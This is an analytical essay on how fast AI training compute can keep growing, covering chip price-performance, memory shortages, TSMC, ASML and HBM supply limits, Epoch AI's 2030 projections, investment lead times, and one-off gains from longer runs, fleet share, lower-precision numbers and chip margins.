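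Rising memory prices can make computing more expensive even while processors improve. Nvidia's B200 costs $6,400 to produce, including about $3,200 for memory, and we assume here that it sells for $37,000. If memory prices double and Nvidia passes on only the extra $3,200, the chip's price rises 9%. A year's 1.4-fold improvement in speed per dollar then shrinks to about 1.3-fold. If Nvidia instead keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises by half, and the buyer gets 7% less speed per dollar than a year earlier, even though the chip is faster. The effect of a memory shortage on buyers therefore depends as much on the seller's pricing as on the cost of memory.

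The Asterisk article described a different problem with memory. Over 20 years, the speed at which chips could read memory had grown only 30-fold, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. The article estimated that if memory speed were the limit, the compute used in training runs could grow at most threefold by 2030. Growth has already far exceeded that, as Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Memory has also become faster. One HBM stack transfers about 0.8 terabytes a second on an H100, 1.0 on a Blackwell and 2.75 on a Rubin. Designers have so far overcome the bottleneck by buying more and better memory, which has raised memory's share of chip costs.

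### When useful capacity grows faster than FLOP/s

Speed per dollar doesn't count better memory or faster links between chips, though these largely determine how many users a chip can serve. Li's November 2026 Epoch AI study, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured capacity for inference with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold.

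The measure estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has a stored context of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A Russian-language report on the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says total capacity grew by a factor of 4.2 to 5.1 (90% interval) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for such work but only 50% of its total peak speed.

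There are two reasons not to extend the 4.6-fold growth into the future. First, it is based on calculated capacity, and in a test with Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 delivered only about half of what the calculation predicted. Second, the step to Blackwell was unusually large, and the next one, from the GB300 to Rubin, should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold per chip. Nvidia claims that a Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 system, but that figure is a poor guide to the average gain. It is for one model at a demanding response speed, where the GB300 system does especially badly.

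Better memory also helps training, though less than it helps inference. Post-training for reasoning models consists largely of generating text, which resembles inference, so better memory raises chip utilisation in that part of a run. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore get more training from chips with the same peak speed. In the equation for training compute, this gain is part of utilisation, so including it in price-performance as well would count it twice.

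### Would chips keep improving if spending stalled?

All these improvements happened while spending on chips was rising steeply. In constant dollars, quarterly purchases of AI chips grew from about $4bn at the start of 2023 to about $60bn at the end of 2025. Scenarios in which budgets stop growing usually assume that price-performance keeps improving at its past pace. An objection to this assumption is that chip makers pay for research out of revenue, so if sales level off, research budgets will too, and progress might then drop to almost nothing.

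The best-known evidence that chip progress needs ever more research is from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in between, so each needed about 15% more research than the one before:

18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

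At 1.4 times a year, price-performance doubles in about two years. Suppose the research budget stays constant and each doubling needs 15% more research than the last, a pattern taken from transistor density. Each doubling then also takes 15% longer, so four take a little over ten years instead of eight, and the fourth alone takes about three. Over the decade, progress slows from 1.4 to about 1.25 times a year, which is a substantial loss but far from a complete stop. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because price-performance also depends on memory, packaging and competition.

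The usual reply to the objection is that the price trend has outlasted each of its causes. Transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011, but computing per dollar kept improving through better designs, specialised circuits and packaging. Predictions of what would sustain the trend next have often been wrong, so the trend itself may be a better guide than any list of its causes. This is a fair argument against forecasts of a sudden stop. It is weaker as an argument that spending doesn't matter, because research spending kept growing as one cause replaced another, and nobody has seen the trend continue on a flat budget.

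An early slowdown is less likely for two other reasons. First, semiconductor research takes many years to reach products, so much of the research companies paid for during the boom has yet to appear in chips. The sixteenfold rise in purchases since 2023 has not clearly raised the rate of improvement, which suggests that a halt in spending growth would also take years to affect it. Second, makers of phones and other computers also pay for better transistors, though perhaps not at the pace AI customers are used to.

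If spending levelled off, chip prices could fall at first, because demand for HBM would stop outrunning supply and chip sellers would have to compete harder for orders. Buyers might then see several years of good price-performance while the research behind later generations was already slowing.

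## How fast chip factories and data centres can expand

Better chips raise training compute only if factories can make enough of them, and few companies can. TSMC makes the processors with ASML's machines and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Cloud companies then install the finished chips in data centres. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these stages.

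Making a chip in an existing factory takes months, but adding factories takes years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

### Lithography machines and wafers

The most advanced processors require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1bn, or about €240m each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that pace it would sell 68 a year. Processor and memory manufacturers each accounted for roughly half of ASML's equipment sales that quarter.

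ASML delivers its chipmaking machines more than a year after they are ordered, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*. The company had already announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2028, but in October 2026 it said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to add more. It has begun building a second site in the Netherlands but does not expect to finish the first phase until 2029. Until then it is trying to build each machine faster, and it also sells upgrades that make installed machines more productive.

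A wafer factory, or fab, takes even longer to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to begin mass production, the news site Focus Taiwan reported. A fab that TSMC approved at the end of 2026 would therefore start mass production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Most new capacity before 2030 will have to come from fabs already under construction.

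TSMC is building about 20 fabs around the world, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). The company expects its capacity for 2 nm chips to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan and Japan should follow in 2028. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from at most $56bn to between $60bn and $64bn, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

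In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI found that TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew only 8% a year. If that relationship held, even 50% annual growth in capital spending would raise wafer capacity by only about 27% a year.

### Packaging and memory

TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. On these estimates, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, far faster than TSMC's wafer capacity usually grows. In October 2026 TSMC said that demand for CoWoS remained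 strong and that it would work with customers to provide enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

HBM supply has also grown quickly. Micron valued the market at $18bn in 2024 and $35bn in 2025, though those figures reflect higher prices as well as more memory. All three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out by May 2026, when Epoch AI reported that some customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines in them. Making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) described a once-in-four-decades shortage in which memory prices were doubling again. Manufacturers are responding by buying more equipment, and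 ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory production to rise by about 75% in 2026.

### Which stage limits output now

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed about once a year. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. As TSMC expanded that output, high-bandwidth memory became the bottleneck, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies took almost all of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

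Advanced wafers also became scarce in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC's management said in October that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could supply. Memory and 3 nm wafers thus both limit output in late 2026, and more of one would help little without more of the other. Public evidence does not show which limits output more.

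Wafers were not a serious limit earlier because AI chips used only a small share of them. Romeo Dean, a forecaster, estimated that they used 5% to 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for that year are 11% to 12%. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI chip designers could outbid the makers of those products because the processor dies are a tiny part of an AI chip's price. They could not get much more packaging or HBM by outbidding other buyers, because AI chips already used almost all of both.

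AI chip production can grow faster than total wafer output while it uses only a small share of the wafers. Suppose AI chips start with 12% of leading-edge wafers and total output grows 20% a year. AI chip production can then double every year for about four years before it uses every leading-edge wafer. After that, it can grow only as fast as total output, at 20% a year.

AI's share is now much larger. SemiAnalysis puts AI-related chips at just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and expects 86% in 2027, partly because Nvidia's Rubin generation uses that process. The older figures covered all wafers from 3 nm to 5 nm, so the two are not directly comparable. But in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai, 3 nm chips brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5 nm chips 28% and 2 nm chips 8%. If AI accounts for almost 60% of the 3 nm revenue, it accounts for more than a quarter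 of the revenue from all three, even if none of the 2 nm or 5 nm chips were for AI. (SemiAnalysis's category may include some processors and networking chips that work alongside AI chips.)

If AI chips' share of 3 nm production rose from 60% to 86%, AI chip output would grow by a factor of 1.43, even without new factories. Going from 86% to 100% would add only a further factor of 1.16. AI chips can also move to the 2 nm process, where phones still use much of the capacity, so the capacity that AI can take over from other products will not run out all at once. After that, growth in AI chip output would depend on growth in leading-edge wafer output, which might be 20% to 30% a year. If speed per square millimetre also kept growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, the total computing power of newly made AI chips would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 a year.

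### Worldwide chip sales

Growth is currently faster than that. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. This was much slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold.

The growth in AI chip sales during 2023 would have been hard to repeat. According to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Google sold chips equivalent to about 117,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later, or 5.9 times as many. They sold 3.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 1.6 times as powerful, mainly because Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100. Sales had also started from a low base, just after the release of ChatGPT.

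Growth since then fits what the factories could produce. Packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 and speed per unit of chip area rose 1.35-fold, which together imply about 2.5-fold growth in total computing power. The match is partly luck, because the mix of chips changes from year to year and the factories do not always run at full capacity.

Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A new chip model can change the totals quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the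 increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

Chips still have to reach a working data centre after they are sold. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter after sale. Most data centres take one to two years to build, but xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. Companies can also open a large campus one building at a time and build it while factories make the chips. A shortage of data centres is therefore easier to fix than a shortage of chip factories, provided there is enough electricity.

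### What Epoch AI thought possible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It concluded that runs of this size were probably feasible. It considered only technical limits, not whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

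For each of four possible bottlenecks, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and converted the result into FLOP. It assumed that training runs would last two to nine months in most cases.

| Bottleneck | Supply available for one run | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
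| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The United States had roughly 40 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, it would have about 90 GW in 2030, of which Epoch AI expected uses other than AI to take 60 GW. The largest company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. It would be 5,000 times larger than the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW, but more efficient chips, 8-bit numbers and a longer run would cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 24.

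Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It assumed that data-centre chips would take about 20% of leading-edge wafers, that one developer would own 10% to 40% of the chips, and that most of these would be available for training. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

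The data limit depends on how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla scaling, is to increase both in proportion, so training on 30 times as much data takes 30 times as many parameters and 900 times as much compute. The indexed web has about 30 times as much text as the largest known training datasets of 2024, which would allow runs of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and audio raise the limit. Synthetic data could raise it much further, though Epoch AI called this speculative.

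Latency limits training runs because the model's parameters change after each batch of data, so the training steps must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum amount of time. Larger models need more steps, and beyond a certain batch size, the model learns little more from bigger batches. This limit is too high to matter much before 2030, and distance between data centres tightens it only slightly. Synchronising all sites on an 11,000 km fibre loop around the United States would take 110 milliseconds, which still allows 240 million steps in 300 days.

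Two years later, the forecast has held up fairly well. If the largest training run had quadrupled in compute each year since GPT-4, it would have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The same rate gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026. There is no public estimate of a run that large, but a system the size of Abilene could do one in about three months. To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to roughly triple each year.

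In its study, Epoch AI was too cautious about chip supply. Packaging capacity grew faster than its projected range in 2024 and near the top of that range in 2025, and AI already uses a larger share of leading-edge wafers than the study assumed for 2030. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million H100-equivalents for five months, using 8-bit numbers. The largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. If the size of the largest site keeps growing 3.3 times a year, it will reach 20 million in early 2029. At 2.5 times a year, it will get there in autumn 2029. But the study used a high estimate of how much compute goes into training. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final training runs of released models, so the largest feasible run would require a large change in priorities.

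Power looks like the harder limit for a run of that size. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus has about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. With today's Blackwell racks, 20 million H100-equivalents would draw almost 16 GW before cooling, or about 7 GW by late 2029 if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.28 a year, as Epoch AI assumed. Developers can afford the electricity, since the 2024 study estimated that powering chips in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves, even if developers have to pay for the power plants. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transformers take up to two years to arrive, connecting a new plant to the American grid takes five years on average, and a transmission line takes about ten. Epoch AI thought it unlikely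 that a single local power network could supply more than 10 GW, so the largest runs may have to spread over several regions.

### Do longer lead times slow the build-out?

Epoch AI's study examined how much growth supply would allow if developers pushed for it. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also of Epoch AI, argued that investors would not fund growth that fast, because nobody knows what AI systems a thousand times larger would earn, and building them would cost at least a thousand times more. They expect investors to prefer scaling up perhaps tenfold at a time, releasing products at each step and seeing what they earn before paying for the next. They cite the disbelief of investors and chip manufacturers when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7tn for AI infrastructure in 2024.

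Each step also takes longer than the one before, because a larger investment requires things that take longer to build:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30m | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30m–$1bn | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3bn | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10bn–$30bn | 2–3 years |
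| Upgrading an existing fab | $30bn | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300bn | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude from these figures that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15bn worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay it until about 2035. Growth in training compute might not slow at first, because a developer can sustain a fivefold annual increase for another one to two years by moving compute from other uses.

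The five-year delay depends on how the extra time adds up. Going from $15bn to $1tn takes a little under two tenfold steps. If the first step takes one year longer than before and the second takes two years longer, the cluster arrives in late 2033 rather than 2035. Edelman and Ho also mention an increase of eight months per step, which would bring the date forward to late 2032, and call four months plausible, which would make it late 2031.

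Most of the increase in lead time comes from the last row of the table. Lead time grows by about six months to a year from $3bn to $30bn, and by more than two years from $30bn to $300bn, because that step requires new fabs. Wei's figure of three to five years for a fab supports the estimate in that row. But TSMC builds for all of its customers together rather than waiting for one developer to invest $300bn, and some of the fabs that a developer will need in 2029 are already under construction.

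Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. If benchmarks came to predict economic value more reliably, investors might not have to wait for a product's revenue. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did with Colossus 1, or apply for permits before the funding is in place. A government could pay for a crash programme, and AI or robots might eventually speed up design and construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than their central estimate.

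Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. This drop in growth is weak evidence for their explanation of the slowdown they predicted, because most of it happened before 2025 and followed an exceptional year for the H100. Their argument also implies that growth should keep slowing as investments get larger, but the signs of that since 2024 are not statistically significant. Worldwide sales also differ from one developer's stock of compute, which can grow faster if the developer gets a larger share.

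Other evidence from 2026 points against a strong effect so far. OpenAI committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold growth Edelman and Ho started from. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's newer projection is January 2028. Chip buyers have offered to finance memory factories, and some of ASML's customers want to order machines for 2030, long before they can know what the current systems will earn. Such offers can still fall through if revenue disappoints. Sales figures for 2027, Rubin's first full year, will show more clearly whether growth of 2.5 times a year can continue.

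## Gains in training compute that can be made only once

A developer can put more compute into its largest training run even if its budget stays flat and chips stop improving. It can train for longer, move chips from other work, switch to less precise numbers or find a chip seller that accepts a smaller profit. Each of these sources of compute is finite, so it provides only a one-off gain. Part of the growth since 2020 came from sources like these, so a forecast that extends the trend assumes that they will last.

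### How long a run should be

A longer training run performs more operations, but if the developer needs the model by a certain date, the run also has to start earlier, with older chips and training methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the length at which these two effects balance.

Suppose that the run starts L years before the finish date, and that price-performance and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The chips and methods chosen at the start are then worse than the best ones at the finish by a factor of e^(−gL). Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore follows

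effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

Its derivative with respect to L is proportional to (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is zero at the best length, L = 1/g. Any longer run is worse than one that starts later.

Epoch AI uses yearly improvement factors of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year

L = 1/1.40 ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

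Uncertainty about the two inputs widens the estimated limit on run length to between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing replaces its contribution, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

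The remaining gain from longer training runs depends on how long runs take now, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI's trend and limit together imply runs of about seven months in late 2026, so lengthening them further could increase training compute by a factor of only 1.2. If frontier runs still take three and a half months, the factor is 2.5.

The gain in effective compute is smaller than one would expect from either figure, because effective compute changes little with run length near its maximum. At these rates of progress, a run of three and a half months achieves 74% of the maximum. Extending it to 8.6 months multiplies its duration by 2.5 but its effective compute by only 1.36, since the developer has to start five months earlier. This may be why developers have been slow to use the reserve, especially when they lose customers by releasing late.

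Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile:

| Algorithms, per year | Price-performance, per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 1.35 | 7 months |
| × 3 | × 1.35 | 8.6 months |
| × 2 | × 1.35 | 12 months |
| × 1.5 | × 1.2 | 20 months |
| × 1 (no progress) | × 1.35 | 3.3 years |

The top two rows cover most current estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, ranging from 2.8 times a year to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of 4 times a year. If progress slowed to the rates in the fourth row, developers could more than double the length of their training runs, offsetting part of the slowdown.

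Rising budgets shorten the best training run, because a developer that waits to start can afford a bigger system. Sevilla and colleagues at first found that this effect disappears if the developer can add new chips during the run. A case they added in May 2026 shows that some of the effect remains when algorithms are also improving, because the new chips have to use the methods chosen at the start. If spending grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, their formula gives a best length of about seven months instead of 8.6.

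The model assumes a fixed finish date, which real developers may not have. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the developer whose run is closest to the best length will have the strongest model in any given quarter. They also expect real runs to be shorter than the formula suggests, because hardware fails and developers are reluctant to commit to long projects when progress is unpredictable. However, the model treats training methods as fixed from the first day. A developer can choose its post-training methods months later, so a long run has a smaller disadvantage than the formula implies.

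### How much of the fleet one run can use

A developer's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the fleets of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together made up 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still below half if the frontier labs inside Google and Meta are included. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, recommends posts and advertisements, or runs smaller developers' models.

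The leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of that stock and kept outgrowing it at the same rate, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Taking a larger share of the world's chips requires more spending, so a developer whose budget has stopped growing can gain little this way.

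A developer can give one run a larger part of its existing fleet without spending more money. OpenAI has room for less than a tenfold increase, even though its final runs took only about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024, because a run can occupy much of the fleet for a few months and still be a small part of the year's bill. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. It estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, which suggests about 200,000 in the middle of 2024. The run would then have occupied between 20% and 50% of the fleet while it lasted.

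The share available on a single campus has probably fallen since. If OpenAI's fleet quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it will reach about 7 million H100-equivalents. The Abilene campus, with about a million, would be roughly 15% of that. A run that used half the fleet would be 3.3 times as large as one that used all of Abilene, and a run that used 30% of the fleet would be twice as large.

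Half is a plausible ceiling for OpenAI, which used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's $8.95bn compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose the split between training and research.

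Taking chips away from serving customers would be expensive. Anthropic earned $16.3bn in those six months from $2.4bn of serving compute, almost $7 for each dollar, and told investors that demand exceeded its compute. Most of the chips for a larger run would therefore have to come from experiments. But developers use experiments to find better algorithms, and a developer that stopped them for nine months could lose more from slower algorithmic progress than it gained from the larger run.

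Some forecasters doubt that training will get a larger share of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that a leading developer will shift compute towards automated research. Experiments would use 35% of the developer's compute, generating synthetic data 20%, and training runs about 20%.

### Training across several sites

At the end of 2025, xAI had most of its chips at two sites in Memphis. OpenAI's fleet is more spread out, and Abilene would hold only about 15% of it, so a training run on half of the fleet would have to span several campuses. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch. The sites then average their parameter updates before the next step. The chips sit idle while the updates travel between sites, unless the connection is very fast.

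A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each group of chips take many steps alone before it exchanges the accumulated changes with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the connection speeds needed to keep chips computing 90% of the time, for a model with 5 billion parameters in two data centres:

| Method | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
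|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 183 Gbit/s | 37 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.0 Gbit/s | 0.59 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, changes sent as 4-bit numbers | 0.75 Gbit/s | 0.15 Gbit/s |

A frontier model is far larger. If traffic grows in proportion to parameters, a model with a trillion parameters and five-second steps would need about 7,400 Gbit/s with ordinary data parallelism. Dedicated lines could carry that, since one pair of modern optical fibres carries around 30,000 Gbit/s and a cable can hold dozens of pairs. DiLoCo would need about 120 Gbit/s, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can reduce how much the model learns from each operation.

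Developers have already trained large models across more than one data centre. According to SemiAnalysis, Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way, and by 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to train across several campuses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes GPT-4.5 as trained by one developer at many sites, and Grok 3 as trained at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10bn with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

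Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Connecting sites therefore looks feasible, and the main obstacle to using half the fleet for training is that those chips would have to stop doing other work.

Computers outside the large developers' fleets add little. Training runs that volunteers and small companies carry out together over the internet use about twenty times as much compute each year as the year before, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

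### Less precise numbers

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, because the circuits that multiply them are smaller and there is less data to move. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers and 10 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers. Moving a training run from 16 bits to 4 could therefore give at most four times as many operations from the same chips.

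Training consists of many tiny adjustments, which a short number may round away. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. To preserve these adjustments, developers keep a precise master copy of the parameters and use short numbers only for the large multiplications. They also give each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that the few available values cover the range the block needs.

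Eight-bit training works on large models, but it is not universal. DeepSeek used it for most of the arithmetic in training its 2024 V3 model. Among the MiniMax and Z.ai models whose costs Denain and Wu estimated, developers reported 8-bit training only for MiniMax-M2. For that model, Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed 1.5 times the 16-bit figure, rather than double.

The evidence for 4-bit training is thinner. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, and its accuracy came close to that of an 8-bit version. They kept some of the more sensitive layers at higher precision, so the gain in speed was smaller than the chip's specifications suggest. Nvidia sells chips designed for 4-bit arithmetic, so it has an interest in the result. A frontier developer that adopted the format would be risking a run costing hundreds of millions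 of dollars on a method with a short record.

A developer that already trains in 8 bits can at most double its training compute by moving to 4 bits, and 1.5-fold is a more cautious guess. Formats shorter than 4 bits can represent so few values that another full doubling looks doubtful. Some forecasts already include part of the gain from shorter formats. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed wherever they support it, so anyone who turns those figures into FLOP at 8-bit speed should not add the gain from moving from 16 bits to 8 again.

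### The chip seller's margin

Buyers of Nvidia's chips pay far more than the chips cost to make. If competition or in-house designs removed that margin, the same budget would buy a larger system. One forecaster estimated the most this could save on a campus of 100,000 H100s, which costs about $49,000 per chip, including almost $34,000 for the servers. On the extreme assumption that 90% of the server price is profit, removing that profit would save about $30,400 per chip, or 62% of the total cost. The same budget would then buy about 2.6 times as much hardware (1/0.38). If chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same gain takes about 2.8 years.

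The same forecaster later put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre. Without that margin, the same budget would buy 1.33 times as much hardware, equal to about ten months of chip improvement. Blackwell's component costs suggest a figure between the two estimates. A chip that sells for about $37,000 costs about $6,400 to make, and the difference is 55% of the $55,600 per chip that a complete system costs at Abilene. But part of that difference pays for the research and software a seller needs to develop the next generation of chips.

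Google has already collected much of this gain with its own TPU chips, and other developers are following, at least in part. Anthropic's filing lists about $161bn in leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom and at least $114.5bn of TPU capacity from Google. Anthropic also has deals for chips from Amazon and AMD. But when a developer rents such chips, the new seller may keep some of the saving. The high estimated cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus also suggests that in-house chips don't guarantee a cheap system.

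Falling margins may also account for part of the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, since much of Blackwell's gain came from a lower price per unit of chip area. A forecast that assumes that rate for decades may therefore already include much of the one-time gain from lower margins.

### How many years the reserves buy

The table shows how many years of growth each reserve could replace at two rates: 1.4 times a year, the pace of chip improvement alone, and 3.3 times a year, the recent growth of the largest training systems. It leaves out the leaders' growing share of world compute, which requires larger budgets.

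In practice, no developer could get the maximum gain from all four together, because it would have to be still training in 16 bits, paying the highest conceivable margin and able to spare half its fleet for almost nine months. That run would use 36% of a year's compute, against about 7% for OpenAI's final runs in 2024. Mid-range factors of 1.5 for duration, 2 for the share of the fleet, 2 for number formats and 1.6 for margins multiply to about ten. A tenfold gain would replace almost seven years of chip improvement, but only about two years of growth at the recent pace.

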